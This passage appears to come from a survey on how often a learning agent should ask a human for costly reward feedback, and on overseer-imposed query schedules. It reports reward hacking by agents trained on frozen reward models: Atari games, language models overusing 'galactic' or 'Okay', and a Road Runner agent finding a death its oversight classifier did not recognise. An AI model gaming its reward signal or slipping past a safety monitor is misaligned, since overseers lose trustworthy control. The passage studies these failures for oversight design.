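Schulze and Evans first tested both algorithms on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8, with $c = 0.5$, horizons of up to 40 steps and 200,000 simulations per decision. Over 30 steps, always pulling the better arm yields 24 on average, three queries would reduce that to 22.5, and pulling at random yields 15. BAMCP++ mostly stayed close to the return from the better arm minus three queries, while BAMCP was closer to random. At a horizon of 30, the ideal agent would always query in the first few steps, but BAMCP almost never did, and at 50 it queried with low probability.

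BAMCP++ did badly at a horizon of 12, although the ideal agent still queries in runs that short. With so few steps left, a query is worthwhile only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures that begin with a query contain mistakes. At a horizon of 15, BAMCP++ still rated not querying as better after 100,000 simulations.

The underlying weakness also appears without query costs. Schulze and Evans also ran BAMCP on an ordinary problem with two loops, where the agent always sees its rewards but has to complete a long loop several times before exploring it becomes worthwhile. BAMCP's performance fell rapidly once the loops were longer than four steps, and it ended up no better than a simple value learner.

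Tucker and colleagues repeated the two-arm test with other methods. The mind-changing cost heuristic, which needs far less computation, also stayed close to the three-query line, including at shorter horizons, where BAMCP++ was at chance until about step 15. Tucker and colleagues' own algorithms did worse than chance at their usual settings, and matched or beat the other two methods only when the researchers raised a parameter that is nominally a probability to values such as 50 or 250. So agents can miss the ideal schedule even in a problem with two arms and 40 steps, and how far they miss it depends on small changes in method or settings.

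Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with the mind-changing heuristic and the *first-N rule*, which queries each action in each state only on the first $N$ visits. They tested all three on 25 random problems, each with five states and three actions, and on Early Fork and Late Fork problems of several sizes. The table gives average returns after query costs.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
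|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, five corridor steps, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, five corridor steps, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, five-step branches, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, five-step branches, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

On the random problems, BAMCP++ earned more without asking more often, so it probably chose better where to ask. It was helped by starting beliefs that matched the distribution from which the experimenters drew the problems. In the last row, the agent must plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations per decision, and the fixed count scored 10 points more out of a possible 50.

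That result matters because an overseer could impose the first-N rule without consulting the agent's estimates. But the test suited the rule, because Schulze and Evans had tuned $N$ on similar random problems, every reward was 0 or 1, and the best actions were rarely close in value. If one action's rewards had a variance of 1 and another's a variance of 1,000, the second would need 1,000 times as many queries for an equally precise average, so no single $N$ would suit both. The first-N rule also queries states that the agent cannot avoid.

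### Pricing each reward separately

Krueger and colleagues tried to improve on a fixed $N$ in two ways. One group of agents ran simulations to decide which $N$ would work best, in some versions again before every episode. The other group gave each action in each state its own number of queries,

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}[R(s,a)]}{c},$$

where $E$ is the number of episodes left, $k$ sets how eager the agent is to ask, and VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly. With $k = 1$, $c = 10$ and a gain of 0.01 per episode, the agent makes about four queries if 4,096 episodes remain and one if 1,000 remain.

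The agents ran for 4,096 episodes on two environments of length ten, at query costs of 1 and 10. The value-of-information agents did better on the Y-shaped problem because they did not query the unavoidable states. The agents that tuned a single $N$ did better on a chain whose only reward is at the far end. The value-of-information agents collected more reward there, but their additional query costs exceeded the additional reward.

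They also made relatively few queries in the early episodes, when answers are most useful. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the agents' estimates, which came from one randomly drawn version of the environment per episode. Suppose a reward matters in one version out of ten and is worth four queries. In nine episodes out of ten, the agent draws a version where the reward doesn't matter and asks nothing. In the tenth, it estimates that the reward is worth about 40 queries, and it may keep asking in such episodes long after the fourth query. The agent therefore starts asking too late and ends up asking too much. Drawing more versions per episode would make it ask earlier.

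Agents that never queried did remarkably well on the chain when each query carried a penalty of 10. Krueger and colleagues think this was because the task was hard and the agents began with optimistic beliefs. An agent that makes no queries is therefore not always malfunctioning.

### Stopping when a question carries too little information

Some robots learn what a person wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, gave such a robot a stopping rule that measures the benefit of a question in bits of information instead of future reward. The robot keeps a belief about $\omega$, the weights that the person places on features such as speed and distance from obstacles. For each possible question $Q$ with answer $q$ it calculates

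$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q),$$

the information that it expects the answer to give about $\omega$, minus the question's cost. It asks the question with the highest total and stops when even that total is negative.

The information term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's. When the person is sure to know the answer, a question is worth 1 bit if the robot assigns equal probability to both answers, and 0.29 bits if it is already 95% sure of one. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the robot stops asking in the second case. Asking the person to choose between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second is worth almost nothing, because the person can't tell them apart.

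Looking only one step ahead is less of a mistake when an agent is choosing questions than when it is pursuing reward. Bıyık and colleagues argue that information has diminishing returns, since a later answer partly repeats earlier ones. If no single question is worth asking now, then on their argument no series of questions can be either.

The argument can fail when the robot chooses each question based on the last answer. Suppose $\omega$ has four equally likely values. One question, costing 1.05, tells the robot whether the value is in the first pair or the second, and yields 1 bit. Two other questions, one testing for the first value and one for the third, cost 0.85 each and yield 0.81 bits each. Every question costs more than it yields, so the robot stops under the rule. But if it asks about the pair first and then picks the test that splits that pair, it gains 2 bits at a total cost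 of 1.90. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that information gain lacks the adaptive form of diminishing returns, so picking the best next question has no theoretical guarantee, but they keep the stopping rule.

In simulations of four tasks with 100 new users, the rule stopped close to the point where accumulated information minus cost was highest. The experimenters had first set the cost level using 100 other simulated users. But the cost has to be in bits, and it is hard to say how many bits an hour of a specialist's time is worth. The rule also counts information about $\omega$ that could never change the robot's behaviour, so an agent using it might query the reward of the opening position in chess.

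### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can see some rewards only under certain conditions, such as when a monitor is on, and can never see others. An optimistic agent keeps trying forever to see a reward that it can't see, while a pessimistic one assumes the worst about any reward it has not seen and may never look. The paper's algorithm is pessimistic in most episodes but spends the others seeking out rewards it has not yet seen. It outperformed the previous best method on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five.

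In practice, Kazemipour and colleagues made the number of episodes reserved for looking at rewards grow with the logarithm of the number of episodes so far, at a rate they tuned by hand for each task. The agent's estimates of the rewards cannot reduce that number. This ensures that the agent looks at each reward it can see, but gives it little reason to return to one it has already seen. Kazemipour and colleagues leave when to stop looking to future work.

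For bandits, Schur and colleagues improved the stopping rule and the choice of what to query. Their algorithm C3-GP keeps a range of plausible values for each arm and stops querying once no other arm could plausibly beat the current best by enough to justify the query cost. It can also query arms with low query costs in place of similar arms with high ones. As a result, C3-GP's total losses barely changed when the researchers raised the query cost of one arm out of 50, while those of the algorithms by Tucker and colleagues increased. One of those algorithms makes a fixed number of queries for a given horizon and query cost, and Schur and colleagues suspect that it made too many.

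C3-GP begins with a burn-in phase in which it always queries the arm it is least certain about. In a run of 2,000 steps, this phase can last up to 77 queries. Its length depends on which arms the algorithm has queried and on their costs, but not on the answers, so lucky early answers from a bad arm can't shorten it.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a related problem in language models. A model generates candidate answers, a reward model scores them, and a policy decides when to have a verifier check one. How the scores relate to the verifier's decisions is unknown at the start. The goal is to find one verified answer at the lowest total cost, so the policy has to query the verifier to finish, whereas the report writer's objective doesn't require any queries.

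### How to tell that an agent asks too little

To check whether an agent queries too little, a designer can start by lowering the query cost $c$. A sound agent with wide uncertainty queries more as $c$ approaches zero, whereas an agent that relies on plain optimism or Thompson sampling does not query at any positive cost. If a newly started agent makes no queries when each costs a thousandth of a typical reward, the algorithm is probably at fault. If the agent plans by simulation, the designer can also increase the number of simulations. An agent that then queries more often was probably querying too little before.

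On small test problems where the designer knows the best schedule, the timing of an agent's queries helps show whether it is choosing them well. In the two-arm test, BAMCP's low probability of asking in the first few steps was a clear sign of a problem. The total number of queries is less reliable, as the value-of-information agents on the chain showed. In a new environment, a late first query may mean only that the agent is still learning how to get around.

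The most direct way to test whether an agent queries enough is to run it twice, once with its own schedule and once with a few compulsory queries for each action at the start. If the second run earns more on average after query costs, the agent was querying too little. This comparison requires the true reward for everything the agent did, including what it never queried. A simulator can supply that at no cost. For the report writer, the company would have to pay the specialist to grade a sample of reports that the model had not submitted. If those grades fall well below the model's predictions, it stopped querying too soon.

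## When rewards or situations change after the agent stops asking

An agent can stop querying at the best moment, given what it knows, and still go wrong later because the rewards change. Suppose the specialist starts to reject a style of report that used to get full marks. Further queries would soon reveal the change, but a model that has stopped asking for grades will keep writing in the rejected style.

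### Why a stopped agent cannot notice

Two runs of 1,000 reports are identical up to report 100. After that, the risky style keeps earning 1 per report in the first run but earns 0 in the second. By report 100 the model has stopped asking for grades, and nothing else it observes depends on them. It receives the same requests and search results in both runs, so it behaves the same way. If it keeps the risky style, its last 900 reports earn 900 in the first run and nothing in the second. A better algorithm could not tell the runs apart from the same evidence.

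The agent might still ask again, for instance if its rule is to query on every hundredth report or to decide by coin toss. But it would be just as likely to ask in the run where nothing changed.

All this assumes that the agent has no other evidence about its rewards, but real agents often have some. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that asks a person for help when its progress, measured by its return per episode or its distance from a goal, stalls or gets worse. This works because the agent can measure its progress without asking. If a reward model measured progress instead, its scores could stay high after the specialist's standards changed, because it learned from the old grades.

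Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, calculated how much reward an agent can lose from one change if it explores first and then commits to a single arm, as the front-loaded schedule does. In their example, the rewards reverse as soon as exploration ends, so the chosen arm becomes worthless and a rejected arm becomes the best. If the agent tries each arm $m$ times in a run of $T$ steps, it loses at least $T - m$. With two arms, ten tries each and 1,000 steps, it loses 990 of the 1,000 points it could have earned. This is the worst possible timing, and a change near the end of the run would reduce the reward only slightly.

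Asking rarely is also risky. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that an agent that seldom tries an inferior arm must be slow to notice some possible change in it. If the agent tries an arm ten times in 10,000 steps, and the run is divided into 100 blocks of 100 steps, at least 90 blocks contain no tries. The arm could become the best one during any of those 90 without the agent finding out. The problem is worse for algorithms that are efficient when rewards are stable. A standard bandit algorithm whose loss over $T$ steps grows only as $\ln T$ when rewards are fixed has a loss that grows at least as fast as $T/\ln T$ on some problem where they change.

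### Three kinds of change

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, reviewed research on agents that adapt by consulting a record of past experience instead of through further training. If conditions change, old rewards in that record can become misleading, though they can become useful again if earlier conditions return. Run and Ding distinguish what has changed from how easily the agent can observe the change. For an agent that has stopped querying, the first largely determines the second.

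The reward function may change, as when the specialist adopts new standards. Krueger and colleagues base their argument for stopping on the assumption that rewards are stationary, which does not hold in this case. If standards can change, an agent that skips a query is worse informed at the next step, because its last grade has become less reliable. The agent cannot directly observe such a change without a query.

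The agent may also face new situations. Suppose the company trained its model on financial questions and now sends it medical ones. The specialist's standards haven't changed, but the new questions break the assumption that the agent faces the same choice at every step, so querying may be worthwhile again. In this case, the agent has evidence that it should ask again, because it can read the new requests without querying the specialist.

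Finally, the agent's own learning may take it to new situations while the requests and the standards stay the same. This can't happen in the stopping argument, where the agent is a bandit that learns nothing unless it asks. But a report writer that gets better at searching will start to find kinds of sources that no graded report cited. If a language model keeps training on a reward model's scores after its last query, its reports can also drift away from the ones the specialist graded, as happened in experiments with a frozen reward model. The drift may be so gradual that no single report looks unusual.

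In a 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Paul Christiano requires an agent to notice when its context has changed and to ask for rewards again. An agent could do this for medical questions, perhaps by querying when a case is unfamiliar. It could also notice its own drift if it compared its current reports with the graded ones and not just with last week's. But if only the specialist's standards have changed, the agent can't notice, because the context looks the same.

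### How often to recheck

An agent can allow for changes it doesn't notice by rechecking the reward from time to time. The safe-or-risky example shows how much this helps. The safe style still earns 0.5, the risky style earns 1 or 0, and each query now subtracts $c = 1$ from the agent's total. Before each report, with probability 0.02, a new coin toss decides what the risky style earns. Half of these tosses leave its reward unchanged, so the reward changes about once every 100 reports.

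Suppose a grade shows that the risky style earns 1. The probability that no new toss has occurred $k$ reports later is $0.98^k$. If there has been no toss, the style still earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0.5 on average. Its expected reward is therefore

$$0.98^k \cdot 1 + (1 - 0.98^k) \cdot 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.98^k.$$

This is 0.91 after ten reports, 0.68 after 50 and 0.57 after 100. An agent that checks once and then trusts a good result eventually averages 0.5 per report, no better than always writing safe reports. Its one query gains it at most 11.25 points on average after the query cost, however long the run lasts.

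Now suppose the agent writes a risky report and queries it on every $m$-th report. Over a long run the risky style is good half the time, so these checked reports earn 0.5 on average, the same as safe ones. After a good grade, the agent writes the next $m-1$ reports in the risky style, and the $k$-th of them earns $0.5 \cdot 0.98^k$ more than a safe report would. After a bad grade, it writes safe reports and gains nothing. Since half the grades are good, the average gain per report over the safe style is

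$$G(m) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1} 0.98^k - c\right) = \frac{12.5\,(0.98 - 0.98^m) - c}{m}.$$

With $c = 1$, the gain is largest at $m = 26$:

$$G(26) = \frac{12.5\,(0.98 - 0.5914) - 1}{26} \approx 0.148.$$

Over 10,000 reports this adds up to about 1,480 points, compared with 11.25 for checking once. The exact interval is not critical, since checking every 10 or every 100 reports still gains about 0.10 points per report, but checking every five results in a small net loss.

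For any rate of change $\rho$, the same steps give

$$G(m) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{(1-\rho) - (1-\rho)^m}{4\rho} - c\right).$$

When changes are rare, the best interval between checks is roughly $\sqrt{(8c+2)/\rho}$. This gives 22 here, slightly below the exact answer. If rewards change four times as fast, the agent should check about twice as often.

### Is the agent's model at fault?

A defender of agent choice can reply that the agent checked only once because it wrongly assumed that rewards were fixed, so this case doesn't count against letting the agent choose. If it knew that the rate of change was 0.02, it would recheck without being told to. The ideal agent's next check comes 24 reports after a good grade and 29 reports after a bad one, because checking after a bad grade means writing a report that will probably earn less than a safe one. This raises the gain per report from 0.1484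 under the fixed timetable to 0.1487.

The advantage of choosing is tiny in this example, but it can be much larger when each observation is only weak evidence. Engineers study such cases as *quickest change detection*, in which a monitor watches a stream of measurements and has to raise an alarm soon after something changes, with few false alarms. It may skip some measurements to save resources. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) gives a rule with two thresholds for the probability that the change has already happened. The monitor skips measurements while that probability is below the lower threshold and raises the alarm when it passes the upper one. During a pause the probability rises slowly, because the monitor assumes that a change could come at any step, and measurement resumes once it reaches the lower threshold.

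According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), such a monitor can cut its observation costs by more than half while taking at most 10% longer to detect a change than if it took every measurement. It does substantially better than a monitor whose skips the designer fixed in advance. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, found a similar advantage over skipping by coin toss, without assuming any probability for when the change would come. These results support the reply because they show that, with the same number of measurements, a monitor that uses past measurements to decide when to take the next one does better than one that measures at random.

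However, someone had to program each monitor to expect a change, and the classical methods also assume that the designer knows what the measurements look like before and after the change. The monitor's only task is to detect the change, and it gets no reward for cutting measurements further than the designer asks. A reward-maximising agent instead uses its beliefs, which may be wrong, to compare each query with other uses of its time.

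### Who supplies the rate of change

The closest published model to the rechecking example is in *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (Guha, Munagala and Shi, 2007), which studies arms that switch at random between a good state and a bad one, such as radio channels that are sometimes noisy. The agent is given the probability that each arm switches, but all it knows about an arm's current state is what it saw when it last looked and how long ago that was. The paper presents a simple policy that earns at least about half of what the best policy would, and extends the method to agents that must give up some reward to learn an arm's state.

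A report writer would need a source for that probability. The table shows the results when the true rate is 0.02 and the agent picks the fixed interval that would be best for the rate it assumes.

| Rate the agent assumes | When it checks | Actual gain per report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once | 0 in the long run |
| 0.0002 | Every 227 reports | 0.05 |
| 0.002 | Every 74 reports | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | Every 26 reports | 0.15 |
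| 0.1 | Every 16 reports | 0.14 |
| 0.2 or more | Never | 0 |

Moderate errors in the assumed rate of change do little damage. An agent that assumes a rate ten times too low still gets about three-quarters of the possible gain. But an agent that assumes a rate ten times too high never asks, because it expects each grade to go out of date before its benefit has covered the query cost. If an overseer sees no queries, the agent may be assuming either that nothing ever changes or that everything changes too fast for asking to be worthwhile.

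The agent could try to learn how fast rewards change from its own queries. With a check every 26 reports, two consecutive grades disagree about 20% of the time, so 1,000 reports contain around eight disagreements, enough for a rough estimate. With a check every 227 reports, consecutive grades disagree almost half the time, so the agent can tell that rewards change but has little idea how fast. If it has stopped asking, it gets no evidence about the rate and never corrects its initial assumption.

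An overseer who sets a timetable also has to guess the rate, but can work out the largest possible loss beforehand. Suppose the timetable requires a check every 26 reports. If the risky style turns out to be permanently bad, the agent loses 1 for the query and 0.5 for a wasted report at each check, or about 0.06 per report on average. If the rewards never change and the risky style is good, the unnecessary checks reduce the agent's reward by about 0.04 per report. By contrast, if the risky style becomes permanently bad after the agent has stopped asking, the agent loses 0.5 on every report until the end of the run.

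### When the best policy is to stop learning

The reply also assumes that an agent with a correct model will keep learning for as long as there is something important to learn. This is not always so, even in a world that doesn't change. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, trace this finding to a 1974 economics paper by Rothschild. He showed that a seller who tries out prices to learn what customers will pay may never learn the true demand, even when following the optimal policy. In 1984 McLennan extended the result to sellers who can charge any price in a range, and called it *incomplete learning*.

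In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a customer offered price $p$ buys with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ under one possible demand curve and $0.8 - 0.3p$ under the other. Both probabilities are 0.5 at a price of 1, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing about which curve is right. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so a seller who stays at 1 loses 8% or 6% of the possible revenue, respectively. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who always charges the price that looks best for the next customer can settle at this uninformative price. McLennan showed that, for some demand curves, even a seller who plans ahead can settle at an uninformative price if later profits count for less than earlier ones.

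The seller in this example sees the result of every offer but still stops learning, because the price it charges makes the results uninformative. An agent with a query cost stops learning by not asking. Harrison and colleagues' remedy is to keep the seller's price a minimum distance from the uninformative price, which lets the seller learn the truth exponentially fast. Two modified pricing policies based on this result keep total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

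*Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) extends the seller's problem to demand that switches at random. The seller takes these switches into account when maximising profit over an unlimited future. Keller and Rady found two different kinds of optimal behaviour. In one, the seller experiments heavily and tracks demand well. In the other, the seller experiments only moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually gets stuck using only some of the available prices. Which is optimal depends on how fast demand switches and how heavily the seller discounts the future, and a small change in either can make the optimal policy jump from one kind to the other.

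So an optimal agent that expects change does not always track it. The report writer faces a simpler version of this problem. If the true rate of change were 0.2, an agent that knew this would be right, by its own calculation, never to ask, even if the company still wanted the grades.

### Schedules that do not need the rate

Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, asked how well an agent can do if it doesn't know how fast rewards change and can make only $B$ queries in $T$ steps. They measure change by $V_T$, the total amount by which the arms' average rewards move over the run. With $K$ arms, they proved that the worst-case loss of any algorithm grows at least in proportion to

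$$\frac{(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T}{B^{1/3}}.$$

With fixed rewards, the corresponding loss is proportional to $K^{1/2}T/B^{1/2}$. Halving it therefore takes four times as many queries, compared with eight times as many when rewards change.

Part of this loss, which Li and Li call drift regret, comes from changes between queries. Their algorithm, HYQUE, limits drift regret by keeping the gaps between queries from growing too long. It divides the run into blocks and starts several learners in each block, some meant for slow changes and others for fast ones. Each learner begins with a batch of queries, and HYQUE starts the short-lived learners at random times to break up long stretches without a query. If it is using its query budget more slowly than an even pace, it adds queries. If the answers suggest that rewards have changed, it restarts learning from scratch. HYQUE's loss matches the lower limit,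 apart from logarithmic factors.

HYQUE uses the answers to decide which arm to pull and when to start over, but good answers can't lower its query rate, so in effect it has a built-in query floor. However, its guarantee covers only fairly large budgets, those that grow faster than $T^{3/4}$ (1,000 for a run of 10,000 reports), and the algorithm has to know the budget in advance.

Regular queries also help little if the agent weights old answers as heavily as new ones. Mendelson and Tadmor give the example of an agent that usually pulls the arm with the best average so far and sometimes explores at random. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 for the first 500 steps and 1 after that. An agent that explores on 10% of steps tries the second arm on about 5% of steps, so by step 500 it has seen about 25 zeros. The arm's average does not reach 0.5 until the agent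 has seen as many ones as zeros, which takes about another 500 steps. Exploring more often doesn't fix this, because the agent also collects more zeros before the change. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that such an agent can lose at least $T/8$, whatever its exploration rate.

An agent can adapt to changing rewards by forgetting old ones. Garivier and Moulines analysed agents that gradually discount old rewards or use only the most recent ones. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) recommend discounting for a seller whose demand changes smoothly, and repeated tests for change when demand shifts in bursts. The best amount of forgetting depends on how often rewards change. In Garivier and Moulines' analysis, the best memory length halves when the number of changes quadruples.

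This means that requiring ten grades a week isn't enough by itself. If the company trains its reward model on all the grades it has collected, weighted equally, and the specialist's standards change after a year, the new grades could take about another year to outnumber the old ones.

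## What happened when human feedback ended early in training

Several experiments have tested what happens when an agent gets human feedback only early in training. The researchers decided when the feedback ended, but an agent that had chosen to stop asking would have been in much the same position afterwards. In most of these experiments, the agent kept learning from a reward model that received no new human judgments.

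### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the true reward. Three processes ran in parallel:

1. The policy acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. A selection rule took pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour, and a person picked the better clip in each pair.
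3. The reward model trained on the person's choices, and the policy then learned from the updated predictions.

The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. If the predictions for two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability it gives to the person preferring the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the two clips' totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 73%. If the person picks the second, training lowers the first total relative to the second.

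Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and no run needed more than about five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, the results with 5,500 comparisons were more mixed.

### Training on early comparisons only

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, the reward model trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons instead of a person, so they contained no mistakes. The robotics tests used 700 comparisons and five runs per task. The Atari tests used 5,500 comparisons, or 5,000 for the early-only version, and three runs per game.

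The early-only version performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same rally went on endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent meets different situations as it learns, so the early reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots.

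In Pong, the timing of the labels mattered more than their number. An agent given 3,300 labels spread through training played nearly as well as one that learned from the true score, so the result can't be due to the missing 500 labels. Three runs are too few, however, to show how often the endless rallies occur.

### A falling rate is not a stop

The full method also used more queries early in training than late. On Atari, it collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and then followed a decaying schedule like the one in *B-Pref*, with a rate roughly proportional to $5{,}000{,}000/(t + 5{,}000{,}000)$ at step $t$. The rate halves after 5 million steps, but after 50 million it is still one-eleventh of its starting value. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward model that was good from the beginning and could adapt as the agent reached new situations. On Atari, they also trained the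 reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same formula on nine games. In most tests, the agents first imitated an expert's recorded play and then learned from comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps. Under the formula, about 53 labels arrive per 100,000 steps at the beginning and about five at the end, and around 1,600 arrive in the second half of the run. Extending the run by another 50 million steps would add about 1,700 labels under this formula but none under a front-loaded schedule.

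The total number of labels under this formula grows with the logarithm of the run length, as does the minimum that Merlis and colleagues proved for bandit agents. The labeling rate depends only on the step number, so the agent cannot lower it by becoming confident.

In both studies the researchers chose when to collect feedback, but they picked the clips differently. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and picked the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. They called their measure of uncertainty crude and would have preferred to estimate the value of information. Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting clips by disagreement did no better than random selection and slowed the reward model's updates, so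 they picked clips at random.

### Freezing a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested stopping feedback completely. They took the reward model from the most successful run with the full schedule, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch on its predictions. The new agent seemed to have an advantage, because its reward model had learned from all the labels before the agent took its first step, whereas in normal training the reward model starts with only the first batch.

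The frozen reward model did not lead to significantly better play in any game, and it led to much worse play in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the true score plummeted, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Agents in normal training sometimes went through a similar but temporary phase. Once a bad habit became common, the annotator saw clips of it and made choices that lowered its predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. The frozen model had every label from the start, so it was missing feedback on the current agent's behaviour.

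In the other six games, freezing did not have this effect. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar split in tests where the policy kept training on a reward model that the researchers froze after an initial phase. Freezing was good enough when the early data had captured the true reward, but when they had not, as in a test problem called Absent Supervisor, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. In one group of tests, the damage was severe in only one run and average performance hardly changed, so a company that looked only at averages could miss such a failure.

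Continued feedback also has to be accurate. The same paper points out that a reward model that kept learning from a faulty reward signal would learn to reward the hack. In Ibarz and colleagues' tests with real people, the annotators for Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. More comparisons made by the same standard would probably not have corrected this.

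### When a classifier takes over from a person

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, replaced the human overseer with a classifier after 4.5 hours. They defined certain outcomes in each of three Atari games as catastrophes, and a person watched every frame and blocked any action about to cause one. The classifier learned from the person's record to block the same actions. Once it did well on a part of that record held out from training, it took over and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

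This worked in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. Neither agent caused a catastrophe. The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The concept was simple enough to learn from 120 examples of catastrophes.

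The classifier failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on Level 1. An agent can gain by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than on Level 2. An early version of the classifier kept deaths rare for millions of frames. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way of dying that the classifier did not recognise. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote, which chases it throughout the game. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Testing the classifier on the person's record could not have revealed this problem, because the record covered only what the agent did in its first few hours.

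Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames in the original record, and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Better early labels fixed most of the problem, but someone had to look at the agent's later behaviour to discover that some of the labels were wrong.

Their figures are also a reason to collect many labels early. A new Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in every 166 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a person could collect 120 examples in about four and a half hours. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For the same reason, random checks late in training will seldom catch a rare failure. Saunders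 and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

### Language models and fixed reward models

Within 200 training steps, a language model can learn to produce responses that its reward model no longer scores accurately. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to reply to counselling patients and, separately, to write short stories. The model produced 512 responses per step, and a fixed reward model scored them. A separate benchmark for each task estimated true quality.

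When training relied only on the fixed reward model, the predicted scores kept rising while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations, so even starting with many expert judgments did not prevent the decline.

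Baldo and colleagues then tried correcting the reward model once. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each setting a response with a known bad habit against a better one, and trained a new reward model on the old and new data together. When they trained the language model again, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new. On a standard set of test comparisons, the old reward model had been right 78.5% of the time and the new one 78.6%, so this test did not indicate how either would hold up in training.

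The paper's own method reviews the model's responses throughout training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add a penalty for one of them. A smaller model checks every response against the current penalties. The table shows the benchmark scores.

| Training method | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
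|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Fixed reward model with updated penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reviews follow a timetable that the model being trained cannot change. No expert supplied new judgments, so the result shows the value of continued checking by another AI model but not how many expert grades a company needs. The method also cannot penalise a habit until it appears in the responses.

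### Newer labels or more labels

An overseer who keeps collecting labels gets both more labels and newer ones, and either could explain the benefit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closest to separating these two explanations. They ran four rounds of training on a small language model. In each round, a much larger reward model stood in for human annotators and compared responses from the latest policy on 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new reward model on these comparisons, reset the language model to its starting point, and trained it again.

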